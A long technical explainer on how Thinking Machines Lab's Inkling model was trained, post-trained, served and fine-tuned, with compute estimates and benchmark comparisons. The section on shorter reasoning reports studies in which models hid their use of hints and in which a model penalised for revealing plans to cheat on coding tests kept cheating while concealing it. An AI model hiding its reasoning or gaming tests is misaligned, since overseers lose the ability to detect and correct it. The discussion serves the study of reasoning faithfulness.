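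Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption, which a developer can contest. The announcement doesn't mention the threshold, and it is unclear whether Thinking Machines has notified the European Commission or whether the Commission has classified Inkling.

The threshold is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* points out that reasoning models use additional compute when they answer. Inkling is a reasoning model, so customers can get better answers by raising its thinking effort, with no change in its training compute.

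### The hardware and how long it may have run

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 systems. Each is a liquid-cooled cabinet with 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 CPUs, and fast links let every GPU exchange data directly with every other. This suits a Mixture-of-Experts model, because each token's vector has to reach the chips that hold its experts in each of 64 layers. Each cabinet's GPUs together have about 20 TB of memory, enough for Inkling's weights, gradients and Muon's running averages, though training also needs space for intermediate results.

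The company disclosed neither the number of systems nor the length of the run. The compute estimate can still be converted into GPU-hours, using a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a large run reaches only a fraction of this speed, its utilisation. At an assumed 30%, pretraining would take

1.11 × 10²⁵ / (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 3,600) ≈ 4.1 million GPU-hours

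The table shows how the result changes with utilisation, and how long the run would take on two clusters of hypothetical size.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Time on 32 systems (2,304 GPUs) | Time on 128 systems (9,216 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 million | 111 days | 28 days |
| 30% | 4.1 million | 74 days | 19 days |
| 40% | 3.1 million | 56 days | 14 days |

If the company did most of the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which these GPUs perform about twice as fast, the true figure could be close to half. Muon probably made little difference to the speed. NVIDIA trained Kimi K2 on GB300 NVL72 systems with Muon and with AdamW, and throughput was similar.

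NVIDIA is Thinking Machines' partner and supplier. Thinking Machines describes Inkling as its first major training effort and plans to use more compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning in later models.

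## Training after pretraining

To turn the pretrained model into Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab first trained it briefly on other models' answers, then used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The training covered mathematics, coding and tool use, images, audio, chat and safety.

### Learning from other models' answers

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with finished answers. It uses the same −log p penalty as pretraining, but usually applies it only to the answer's tokens.

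Kimi K2.5 is the only source of these answers that Thinking Machines names. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the model had strong results in coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks, which cover much of what Inkling had to learn. The model doesn't accept audio, so Thinking Machines must have obtained any examples with recordings another way.

A short supervised stage greatly reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. For example, if a pretrained model solves a certain kind of coding task once in 10,000 attempts, and worked examples raise the rate to one in ten, the same 10,000 attempts produce 1,000 successes instead of one. The examples also teach conventions, such as how to write a request to a tool and where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

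Thinking Machines Lab says this stage used "a small fraction of compute". It has not disclosed the number of examples or the names of the other models.

### Is "trained from scratch" accurate?

Thinking Machines introduced Inkling as a model it had "trained from scratch". Axios repeated this description in an article that also reported the use of data from Kimi K2.5. Dong Jing's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* ("The first large AI model from OpenAI's former CTO"), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting, states in its headline that Inkling borrowed its architecture from DeepSeek-V3 and was improved with Kimi K2.5.

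The borrowed architecture is the weaker objection, because a published design contains no trained weights and nearly every large language model reuses published designs. Thinking Machines did not start from another developer's weights, and it trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens before the supervised stage. According to the Thinking Machines Lab model card, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, while its teacher, Kimi K2.5, scored 51.3%. Inkling would be unlikely to gain that lead through imitation alone.

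Kimi K2.5's answers reflect Moonshot's own post-training, including its reinforcement learning, so Inkling received some of the benefit of that work just by training on generated text. The small share of compute doesn't show how much this mattered, because the supervised stage determined where reinforcement learning started, and habits from that stage can persist through millions of later attempts. Other developers' models may also have contributed elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab wrote on the European form that third-party models helped to augment data, evaluate it and generate examples, but didn't specify the stage of training.

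The company's wording is correct about the weights, but some developers use the same wording in a stricter sense that also rules out training on answers from other companies' models. Inkling does not meet that standard, so "pretrained from scratch" would be the exact description. Measuring how much those answers contributed would require repeating the reinforcement learning starting from a different set of examples. Outsiders can't do this because Thinking Machines released only the finished model, not the pretrained one.

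### Learning from its own attempts

Each attempt the model makes during reinforcement learning is called a rollout. The task, the tools and the scoring method together form an environment. For example, a coding environment might consist of a faulty program, a command line and tests that a correct repair will pass. Thinking Machines used both synthetic environments and ones people had created.

The company has not named its algorithm, but most methods for language models share a core. The program lets the model attempt the same task several times and subtracts the average reward from the reward of each attempt. The result, A, is called the advantage. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens of an attempt, the program adjusts the weights to reduce

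−A × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Suppose two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and their tokens become more likely. The wrong attempts have an advantage of −0.25, which makes their tokens a little less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

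A model can also become too used to one set of tools. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling in various "harnesses", the programs that connect a model to its tools, and randomised the selection of tools and the format of the requests. One attempt might offer a tool called "read_file" and the next a tool called "open" that does the same thing. The model then has to read each tool's description instead of relying on a memorised name.

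### Asynchronous training

An attempt may take seconds for a short question or an hour for a programming task. In synchronous training, the training program waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, updates the weights and then starts the next batch. If 1,000 attempts run in parallel and take six minutes on average, but the slowest takes an hour, the slots reserved for them are empty 90% of the time.

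Thinking Machines used asynchronous training, which avoids waiting for every attempt to finish before updating the weights. One group of chips generates attempts continuously. Another updates the weights whenever enough finished attempts have arrived, and regularly sends the new weights to the first group.

The drawback is that some attempts are out of date. By the time an hour-long attempt ends, the trainer may have changed the weights many times, so the attempt reflects the behaviour of an older model. A common correction multiplies each token's contribution by

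ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability when the model generated it)

If the older model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, ρ is 1.5, so the token counts 1.5 times as much. Very large ratios can destabilise training, so developers usually cap them or discard attempts that are too old.

A Mixture-of-Experts model makes this harder. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can make the router pick another expert. The two probabilities can then differ even when the weights are identical. Thinking Machines reports that training remained stable through two long continuous runs, but it has not said which corrections it used.

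### More than 30 million attempts

Over the course of this training, Inkling made more than 30 million attempts. Thinking Machines Lab tracked its progress with a combined score on reasoning tests that it kept out of the training, including AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam. The score rose "log-linearly throughout the entire process", which means roughly

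score = a + b × log(amount of training)

Under this rule, every doubling of training adds the same number of points. If going from 1 million to 2 million attempts adds two points, going from 15 million to 30 million also adds two, but takes 15 times as many additional attempts. Steady progress on such a chart therefore means each additional attempt adds less than the one before.

The company's chart supports the claim about the shape of the curve, but its axes have no values, so outsiders can't work out how many points reinforcement learning added or how good the model was beforehand. The curve also can't stay straight forever. Inkling finished at 97.1% on AIME 2026, so nearly all further improvement in the combined score would have to come from harder tests.

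Thinking Machines has not published the compute used for reinforcement learning either, but the length of Inkling's answers allows a rough estimate. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so each token in an attempt takes about 8 × 41 billion operations. Thinking Machines later published the average number of tokens that Inkling produces per task on three tests of agent work. The table shows the estimated compute if 30 million training attempts had the same average length as Inkling's answers on one of those tests.

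| Test used for the length | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 8,400 | 0.25 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 28,600 | 0.86 trillion | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.5% |
| AA-Briefcase | 52,200 | 1.57 trillion | 5.1 × 10²³ | 4.6% |

The figure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out attention over earlier tokens, the text that tools return, and any models that graded the attempts. It could be lower if the training tasks were mostly short. But unless the typical attempt was far longer than in these tests, pretraining took most of Inkling's total compute and reinforcement learning took a small part.

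### One model with adjustable effort

Thinking Machines Lab's developer guide, *Thinking effort*, defines the effort setting as a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. The named levels are none (0.0), minimal (0.01), low (0.3), medium (0.6), high (0.9) and xhigh (0.99). The company's software puts the number into a system message, an instruction that the model reads before the conversation.

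Inkling learned to respond to this message because Thinking Machines changed two things together during reinforcement learning. It varied the effort level in the system message, and it varied the cost that it deducted from the reward for every token. In simplified form,

net reward = reward for the answer − cost per token × number of tokens

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model's chance of being correct is 40% after 1,000 tokens, 65% after 4,000 and 80% after 16,000. The table shows the average net reward under three hypothetical penalties per thousand tokens.

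| Cost per 1,000 tokens | Answer after 1,000 | Answer after 4,000 | Answer after 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.25 | −0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | **0.57** | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.395 | 0.63 | **0.72** |

When the token penalty is highest, the best policy is to answer quickly and accept more mistakes, while at the lowest penalty an extra 12,000 tokens are worthwhile. Because the message changes with the penalty, the model can learn a different policy for each level instead of a single compromise length. One set of weights can therefore serve customers with different budgets.

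The best length also depends on the question. If the model has a 98% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and a 99% chance after 4,000, the shorter answer scores higher even at the lowest cost in the table (0.975 against 0.970). A high setting should therefore lengthen the reasoning on hard problems and have little effect on easy ones. The guide warns that a larger value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response.

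Hugging Face's informal trials fit this description. On five image questions, Inkling used an average of about 1,440 tokens at medium effort, 2,760 at high and at least 3,570 at maximum, where one attempt hit the token limit. But token use varied a lot from one question to the next, and on the bar exam question Inkling used fewer tokens at maximum effort (1,676) than at high (2,137).

Hugging Face's engineers called 0.7 "medium", whereas Thinking Machines' guide uses that name for 0.6, so developers who want to compare results should record the number. The default is 0.9, slightly below the 0.99 that Thinking Machines used for its published scores.

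Setting effort to zero also doesn't guarantee that the model won't reason, because it only learned a tendency not to. Thinking Machines Lab's *Anthropic API Compatible Inference (Beta)* documents a separate switch that forces reasoning off.

### Matching Nemotron with a third of the tokens

Thinking Machines' main evidence for Inkling's efficiency is a comparison with NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Inkling scored 63.8% at its highest effort, and at lower effort it matched Nemotron's 56.4% while generating about a third as many tokens.

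The company tested Inkling at a series of effort levels but, according to its guide, plotted competing models at their "default operating points". The comparison therefore shows how many tokens Inkling saves relative to Nemotron at NVIDIA's default setting. Nemotron might not need three times as many tokens to reach that score, since a setting that uses fewer tokens might lose little accuracy.

Raschka calls the result useful but points out that Inkling's Terminal-Bench score comes from an internal harness, while several of the rival models' scores in the release come from external reports. Each token also takes more arithmetic in a model with more active parameters. Raschka would want a comparison of real serving speed to use the same hardware, numerical precision, batch size and attention software.

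On three other tests, the figures from Thinking Machines Lab show no such saving:

| Test | Inkling's score | Inkling's tokens per task | Nemotron's score | Nemotron's tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 8,400 | 13.8% | 9,500 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,238 | 28,600 | 1,164 | 27,200 |
| AA-Briefcase | 839 | 52,200 | 870 | 47,500 |

Inkling does better on the first two tests using a similar number of tokens, and slightly worse on the third using more tokens. Its scores on the first two match its scores at an effort of 0.99, so these figures probably don't reflect what it could do at a lower setting. They also mean that the one-third figure describes one test at one effort level, so a customer with different work would have to measure the saving again.

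### Rewarding honest probabilities

Rewarding a model for appropriate confidence is harder than rewarding it for correct mathematics or code, which a program can check. Thinking Machines used forecasting questions whose outcomes the company already knew. Such questions are useful only if the outcomes are missing from the model's earlier training data, because otherwise the model may have memorized them.

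The company scored the forecasts with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability it really believes. The Brier score is a common example. If q is the stated probability and the outcome y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is

(q − y)²

Suppose the model's best estimate of an event's probability is 70%. If it reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table compares other reports under a penalty that isn't proper, the absolute difference between q and y.

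| Reported probability | Average Brier penalty | Average distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The distance penalty would teach the model to claim certainty whenever it thinks an event is more likely than not. Under the Brier penalty, a model that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. The same holds for any belief p, because the average Brier penalty for reporting q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

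A single outcome isn't enough to judge whether 70% was the right forecast. Over many questions, though, the penalties push the model towards calibration, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't ensure good forecasts, because a model that gave the long-run average for every question could be well calibrated but unable to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

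Thinking Machines tested Inkling's forecasting on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when the models answer. It tested a different saved version of the model from the one it released. The results are therefore evidence about the training method, but they don't replace a test of the downloadable weights.

### Two graders for long answers

Long factual answers need another kind of reward, because they contain many claims and rarely have a single correct wording. Thinking Machines paired a rubric grader, which scores an answer against a list of things a good answer should do, with a claim-checking grader, which looks for false statements.

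Each grader would create a bad incentive by itself. Suppose a user asks for the causes of a historical event and the rubric lists five. A model that knows three could invent plausible details for the other two and satisfy a rubric grader that didn't check them. A claim-checking grader would catch the inventions, but alone it would reward a single safe sentence that is true but unhelpful. With both graders, the model does best by explaining the three causes it knows and saying that there may be others.

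The quality of the graders limits how well this arrangement works. A claim checker that misses obscure errors rewards the model for making them, and reinforcement learning is effective at finding such gaps in the grading.

### When "I don't know" is the best answer

On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing never lowers the score, so a model trained on such a reward learns to guess. Thinking Machines designed its rewards so that "I don't know" would be the best answer when the model's confidence is low.

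A simple reward with this property gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is above zero only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With c = 1, the model should answer when p is above 50%, and with c = 3, when p is above 75%. These values are only illustrative, but any developer who uses such a reward faces the same choice, because a larger penalty reduces confident errors but also makes the model withhold more answers that are probably right.

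AA-Omniscience, a factual test by Artificial Analysis, scores answers in a similar way, adding a point for a correct answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and giving zero for declining. The Thinking Machines Lab model card lists Inkling's score as 2.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, which means it gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. This is better than Nemotron 3 Ultra (−1) and Kimi K2.5 (−8), but well below Claude Fable 5 (40). The score depends on both what a model knows and how readily it declines to answer rather than guess, so it can't show how much the rewards helped.

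Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately for Inkling-Small, which shares Inkling's post-training methods and learned partly from Inkling itself. Inkling-Small attempted 77% of the questions and got 32% right. It gave wrong answers to 61% of the questions it failed to answer correctly (its hallucination rate), or about 41% of all questions. With a one-point penalty for errors, it would have scored higher by declining every question. Inkling knows more than Inkling-Small and should make fewer errors, but the result suggests that the first version of this training left a strong tendency to guess.

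### Shorter reasoning and what it leaves out

Inkling's reasoning text became terser during reinforcement learning. It dropped what Thinking Machines Lab called "grammatical overhead" but remained comprehensible, and the style of the final answers didn't change. The company published an example of how the reasoning on one mathematics problem changed during training.

In an invented example, an early version might write, "First, notice that 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when we divide it by 5, so we can replace 7 with 2." A later version might write only "7 ≡ 2 mod 5" and continue to the same next step.

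Thinking Machines writes that the reward did not target this style and that "efficiency alone drove the compression". This is accurate but incomplete, because the reward included a penalty for every token. If two attempts reach the same correct answer, the shorter one gets a higher reward, so training favours whatever made it shorter. Articles and connecting words are the easiest words to cut because they seldom affect the result. Thinking Machines adds that Cognition, which makes coding agents, noticed a similar shift while training its model SWE-1.7.

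Inkling's reasoning isn't compressed uniformly. In a sample from Cloudflare's developer documentation, Inkling reports the weather in Paris after a tool has supplied it, and its reasoning consists of two complete, grammatical sentences. The task is so easy that compression would save little text.

Users can check the style themselves because the company's service returns the reasoning separately from the answer. Reading the reasoning is useful for finding mistakes and noticing unwanted behaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Both uses require reasoning that a person can follow and that is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually led to the answer.

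Readable reasoning can be unfaithful. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more honest.

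The kind of pressure training puts on the reasoning matters more. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing its intention. Inkling's token penalty is milder because it applies to all text equally, but it could still remove some admissions of cheating. A sentence such as "I will use the answer I found in the test file" adds to the penalty, and the model can act on the plan without writing it down.

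Thinking Machines says the text remained comprehensible but reports no measurement of this. Because Inkling's weights are public, outsiders could test both properties. They could plant hints, as Chen and colleagues did, and they could insert errors into both the terse reasoning and a version in full sentences, then compare how often readers catch them.

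## What it takes to run and retrain the weights

Tests like these require running Inkling, and few organisations have the hardware to do so. The compressed version is less than a third the size of the original and fits on four of NVIDIA's largest chips. Both versions need special software because Inkling's attention layers and filters are unusual. Some of the company's launch partners have used such software to retrain the model.

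### Sixteen bits or four

The original version stores each of its 952 billion parameters in two bytes, using the BF16 number format, for a total of about 1,905 GB. According to the Thinking Machines Lab model card, this version requires at least 2 TB of GPU memory, which eight B300 or 16 H200 chips provide.

The compressed version uses NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Its four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so every group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor that multiplies the stored values. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.027 is stored as 3, the nearest available value, and later read as 0.03. Including its share of the scale factor, each weight takes 4.5 bits.

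According to vLLM's code, only the routed experts are in 4-bit form, while attention, the dense blocks and the shared experts stay at 16 bits. This keeps most of the memory saving, because the routed experts have 97% of the parameters. It also avoids 4-bit rounding errors in the parts of the model that process every token.

| Part | Parameters | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in 63 layers | 913.2 billion | 4.5 | 513.7 GB |
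| Routed experts in the first expert layer | 14.5 billion | 16 | 29.0 GB |
| Everything else | 24.7 billion | 16 | 49.4 GB |
| Sum | 952.4 billion | | 592.1 GB |

The 16-bit entry for the first expert layer is an inference. NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4*, a guide to running the model, gives the size as about 592 GB, but compressing the routed experts in all 64 layers would reduce it to 571 GB. According to *Inkling Small MXFP4*, the official 4-bit version of Inkling-Small leaves its first expert layer uncompressed. Leaving that layer uncompressed in Inkling too would explain the difference almost exactly.

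The company recommends at least 600 GB of GPU memory for this version, on four B300 or eight H200 chips. B300s can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but on H200s the software has to expand the expert weights to 16 bits as it uses them. Storing the weights in 4 bits therefore saves memory on H200s but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

The compressed version can serve more long conversations than the 16-bit version on half as many chips. Four B300s have 1,152 GB in total, and the compressed weights leave about 560 GB of that for caches and working memory. That is room for at most ten conversations at the full million tokens. Eight B300s running the 16-bit version have only about 400 GB left, room for at most seven.

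Hugging Face also describes a "1-bit" version from Unsloth for more limited hardware, but gives the saving as both 95% and 86%. The 86% figure is more plausible, because a 95% saving would leave only 0.8 bits per weight. At 86%, the file would be about 270 GB.

### How well the 4-bit version works

vLLM's developers compared their 4-bit Inkling with a reference implementation of the same 4-bit version. On the ten-option MMMU Pro questions, the two scored 70.2% and 70.0%. This is good evidence that vLLM's software is correct, but it can't show how much accuracy the compression costs, because the 16-bit version wasn't part of the comparison.

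The same tests provide rare figures for very long texts. They come from a needle-in-a-haystack task:

| Length of the text in tokens | vLLM | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 221,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 294,000 to 513,000 | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| 586,000 to 805,000 | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| 878,000 | 70.9% | 80.9% |

vLLM's developers caution that scores above 800,000 tokens vary more between runs, and each figure in the last row comes from only 110 attempts. Even so, both implementations clearly get worse beyond about half a million tokens, on a task that is easier than most real uses of a long document. Compression may be responsible for some of the decline.

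### Eight layers that guess ahead

A language model normally runs all its layers once for every token it generates. For a single user, much of that time goes into reading weights from memory. Inkling's eight draft layers reduce the number of full passes by guessing several tokens ahead, a method known as multi-token prediction. One round works like this:

1. The main model completes a pass and picks the next token.
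2. The first draft layer combines the main model's final vector with the embedding of that token and guesses the token after it.
3. Each later draft layer does the same with the previous draft layer's output and guess, until there are eight guesses.
4. The main model processes the new token and all eight guesses in one pass. It accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself.

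A round can therefore produce up to nine tokens. If the main model always picks its most likely token, it accepts a guess only when the two match. When it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, LMSYS's software can accept a guess with probability

min(1, p/q)

where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the draft layer's. Suppose the draft layer gives tokens A and B 50% each, while the main model gives them 30% and 70%. The program always accepts B but accepts A only 60% of the time, and it replaces every rejected A with B. The final shares are 30% A and 70% B, exactly as the main model intended. The draft layers change the speed of generation but not the distribution of the output.

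In vLLM's test on four GB200 chips, Inkling generated 140 tokens per second for each user without the draft layers and 380 with them. The prompts had about 8,000 tokens and the answers about 1,000. The average accepted length was 4.5 tokens per round, a figure in which vLLM usually includes the token from the main model.

The speed rose by a factor of 2.7 rather than 4.5 because each round took about 11.8 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary pass. Drafting adds time, and checking nine tokens at once is less efficient in a Mixture-of-Experts model than in a dense one. The nine tokens may need up to 54 different routed experts in a layer, compared with six for a single token, so the chips must read more weights.

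Later guesses are also less useful, since a guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right. If every guess had the same chance of acceptance, an average of 4.5 tokens per round would imply a chance of about 81%, and the eighth guess would be accepted in only 19% of rounds. Modal, a cloud provider, found in its tests that using more than a few draft steps slowed generation. It trained a separate draft model that guesses a whole block at once, and reports 250 tokens per second per user on eight B200s, 67% faster than Inkling's own draft layers at the same total throughput.

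Speeds under a realistic load are lower than vLLM's best figure. NVIDIA replayed 3,541 requests from AI agents, with a median prompt of 64,000 tokens, on eight GB300 chips. With 20 requests running at a time and all eight draft layers on, the median user received about 185 tokens per second.

### Two global draft layers, six local ones

vLLM's code for the draft layers settles the disagreement between vLLM's guide and the configuration in the configuration's favour. It reads the list of local draft layers from the configuration and builds each layer accordingly. The list in Red Hat AI's copy leaves only the second and fourth draft layers able to attend to the whole context, so the lower estimate of their cache, 8.6 GB, is the right one.

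The code also supports the earlier estimate of the draft layers' size. Each layer has an attention step, a dense feed-forward block and a matrix that merges the two input vectors. With the dimensions in the configuration, the eight layers have 5.3 billion parameters in total, which matches the estimate from the file sizes.

### Why Inkling needs special software

Inkling has to add its position bias to the attention scores after comparing queries with keys but before the softmax. This is awkward for fast attention kernels, which are small GPU programs that compute the scores in blocks and never write the full table to memory. *FlashBias*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, explains that adding a bias disrupts this process and removes most of the speed gain.

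Thinking Machines and Colfax Research therefore modified an existing kernel, which Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues designed for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, in *FlashAttention-4* (2026). The modified kernel uses biases that are rearranged in advance, which is faster than calculating the distance between two tokens and looking up the bias for every score. The biases for distances 0, 1 and 2 belong to keys 100, 99 and 98 for a query at position 100, and to keys 101, 100 and 99 for a query at position 101. Shifting each query's row one place further than the row before lines up all the biases for key 100 in a single column, so the kernel can load them in blocks like other data.

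The short convolutions need their own cache, because each filter uses values from the three previous tokens. vLLM stores these values as if they were the keys and values of an extra local layer. LMSYS's program puts them in a memory pool meant for Mamba models, which may be why NVIDIA's catalogue wrongly calls Inkling a Mamba hybrid. When several requests share the same opening text, the server has to restore the convolution values along with the keys and values, or the filters will give wrong results for the first few new tokens.

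Two of the four filters in each layer come right after the chips communicate to add up their partial results. LMSYS merged the filter with this step in a single kernel, which was 2 to 3.5 times as fast as separate kernels and raised total throughput by 5% to 8%. vLLM's developers cut the time their communication kernels take from 40 to 8 microseconds for a single request.

Software that doesn't handle these details correctly can fail without an obvious error. SGLang's documentation warns that its standard draft program "outputs garbage" with Inkling unless the operator sets a special option. vLLM's draft code must normalise token embeddings the way the main model does. Skipping that step lowers acceptance of the first guess from about 85% to 70%. NVIDIA's vLLM setup accepts only text. If an operator forces it to accept an image, the server reports success, but the model never receives the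 image and makes up an answer from the text.

Hardware outside the supported list takes more work. *Running Thinking Machines Inkling model NVfp4*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes how a user got the model running on eight DGX Sparks, small desktop machines. The user had to patch the attention kernel because its version for those chips couldn't read vLLM's cache.

### Retraining all the parameters

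The LMSYS developers also trained Inkling further with Miles, their reinforcement learning program. Their largest run used 48 GB300 chips and updated every parameter. They trained the model on a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and up to about 4,000 tokens per attempt.

Training takes much more memory than running the model. The Adam optimiser typically keeps a 4-byte copy of each parameter and two 4-byte running averages, which take about 11 TB for Inkling. The 16-bit weights and gradients add nearly 4 TB. The 48 chips have about 13.8 TB of memory, so Miles keeps part of the optimiser's data on solid-state drives and loads it when needed.

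LMSYS reports that the reward and the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose steadily. The text gives no starting or final scores, so the run is better evidence that outsiders can retrain the whole model than of how much they can improve it.

### Replaying the choice of experts

The rounding differences between the generating program and the training program matter when two experts are nearly tied. If the scores for the last of the six places are 0.5301 and 0.5300, the training program can reverse their order. It would then calculate the token's probability with an expert that wasn't used to generate the token, and adjust the wrong expert's weights.

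Miles avoids this with routing replay. During generation, the program records the six routed experts in each of the 64 expert layers, or 384 choices per token. The training program then uses the recorded experts instead of choosing again. It still recomputes how much each expert's output counts, so the router keeps learning.

For images and sound, the record of choices has to cover every image patch and audio slice, not just the single marker that stands for the file in the prompt. If the training program counted only the markers, it would match the recorded choices to the wrong tokens.

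In the full-parameter run, the KL divergence between the two programs, a measure of how far their probabilities differ, stayed around 0.001. Very roughly, this means a token's probability typically differed by 4% or 5%. Miles also used matching kernels and corrected for the remaining differences, so the separate effect of routing replay is unknown.

### Retraining a small addition

Most customers don't need to change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original matrix W and learns a small correction from two thin matrices, A and B:

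y = Wx + c × B(Ax)

The constant c is a fixed scaling factor. A reduces the vector x to a few numbers, and B expands them again. The rank is how many numbers A produces. For example, Inkling's query matrix has 50.3 million parameters in each layer. A rank-32 correction to it has 0.46 million, less than 1% as many.

The experts are harder to adapt with few trainable parameters because there are so many of them. In Inkling's scheme, the experts in a layer share the thin matrices that connect to the model's 6,144-number vectors, but each has its own thin matrices on the inner side, which is 3,072 numbers wide. At rank 32, the routed experts need about 4.9 billion trainable parameters in total, compared with 14.5 billion if they shared no matrices.

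LoRA also speeds up reinforcement learning, because the training program has to send only the correction back to the program that generates attempts. In Miles, this cut the time for each update from 49.4 to 2.5 seconds. The training step itself took 85% as long as in full-parameter training.

LMSYS tested LoRA with images on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems. The score on problems not used in training rose from about 0.54 to 0.58. The image component stayed frozen, so the improvement came from how the language model used the image vectors. This single run shows that the method works, but not that Inkling improves more than other models would.

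An operator can serve many customised versions from one copy of the original weights. In an LMSYS test with four simultaneous requests, using four different LoRA corrections instead of one reduced throughput by only 0.9%.

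## What two smaller successors show about the recipe

Thinking Machines Lab has also built two smaller successors to Inkling. Inkling-Small, released on 30 July 2026, has the same architecture at less than a third of the size. It matches Inkling on most reasoning tests but answers far fewer factual questions correctly. Inkling 2 Small, announced on 5 November, changes parts of the architecture and no longer accepts audio.

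### The same design with fewer parameters

Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. Both counts are roughly 3.5 times smaller than Inkling's. It has 42 layers instead of 66. vLLM's *Inkling Small*, a guide to running the model, describes the same architecture and serving configuration as for Inkling. Both models also use the same number of experts per token and a 512-token local window. The 4-bit version of Inkling-Small fits on one B300 chip, whereas Inkling's needs four.

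Because the two models share a design, comparing them can't show whether the shared-expert sink, the position bias or the short convolutions help. Differences in their scores have to come from size, data or training.

The model card recommends recordings of under two minutes for Inkling-Small, compared with 20 minutes for Inkling. Both models process sound in the same way, so the architecture doesn't explain the shorter limit, which probably reflects training.

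### Preview and final scores

When Thinking Machines announced Inkling, it also published scores for a preview of Inkling-Small. The final scores are in the Inkling-Small model card.

| Test | Inkling-Small, preview | Inkling-Small, final | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.6% | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 77.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 52.7% | 64.7% | 63.8% |
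| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 20.9% | 20.6% | 43.9% |
| Audio MC (spoken conversation) | 49.6% | 54.9% | 56.6% |

The final model is slightly ahead of Inkling on the first three tests. Its 2.6-point lead on SWE-Bench Verified amounts to 13 of the 500 tasks. Inkling-Small also leads on GPQA Diamond (89.5% against 87.2%) and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (40.1% against 36.5%), but trails on AIME 2026 (95.5% against 97.1%). On Humanity's Last Exam, Thinking Machines Lab reports that the smaller model leads at every thinking budget, so its lead there doesn't come just from reasoning for longer.

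Inkling-Small scores higher than Inkling on three tests of agent work: GDPval-AA v2 (1,269 points against 1,238), AA-Briefcase (917 against 839) and Toolathlon Verified (54.4% against 45.5%). It scores lower on τ³-Banking (15.5% against 23.7%). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported that Inkling-Small falls behind on agent tasks, but of these four tests, that is true only of τ³-Banking.

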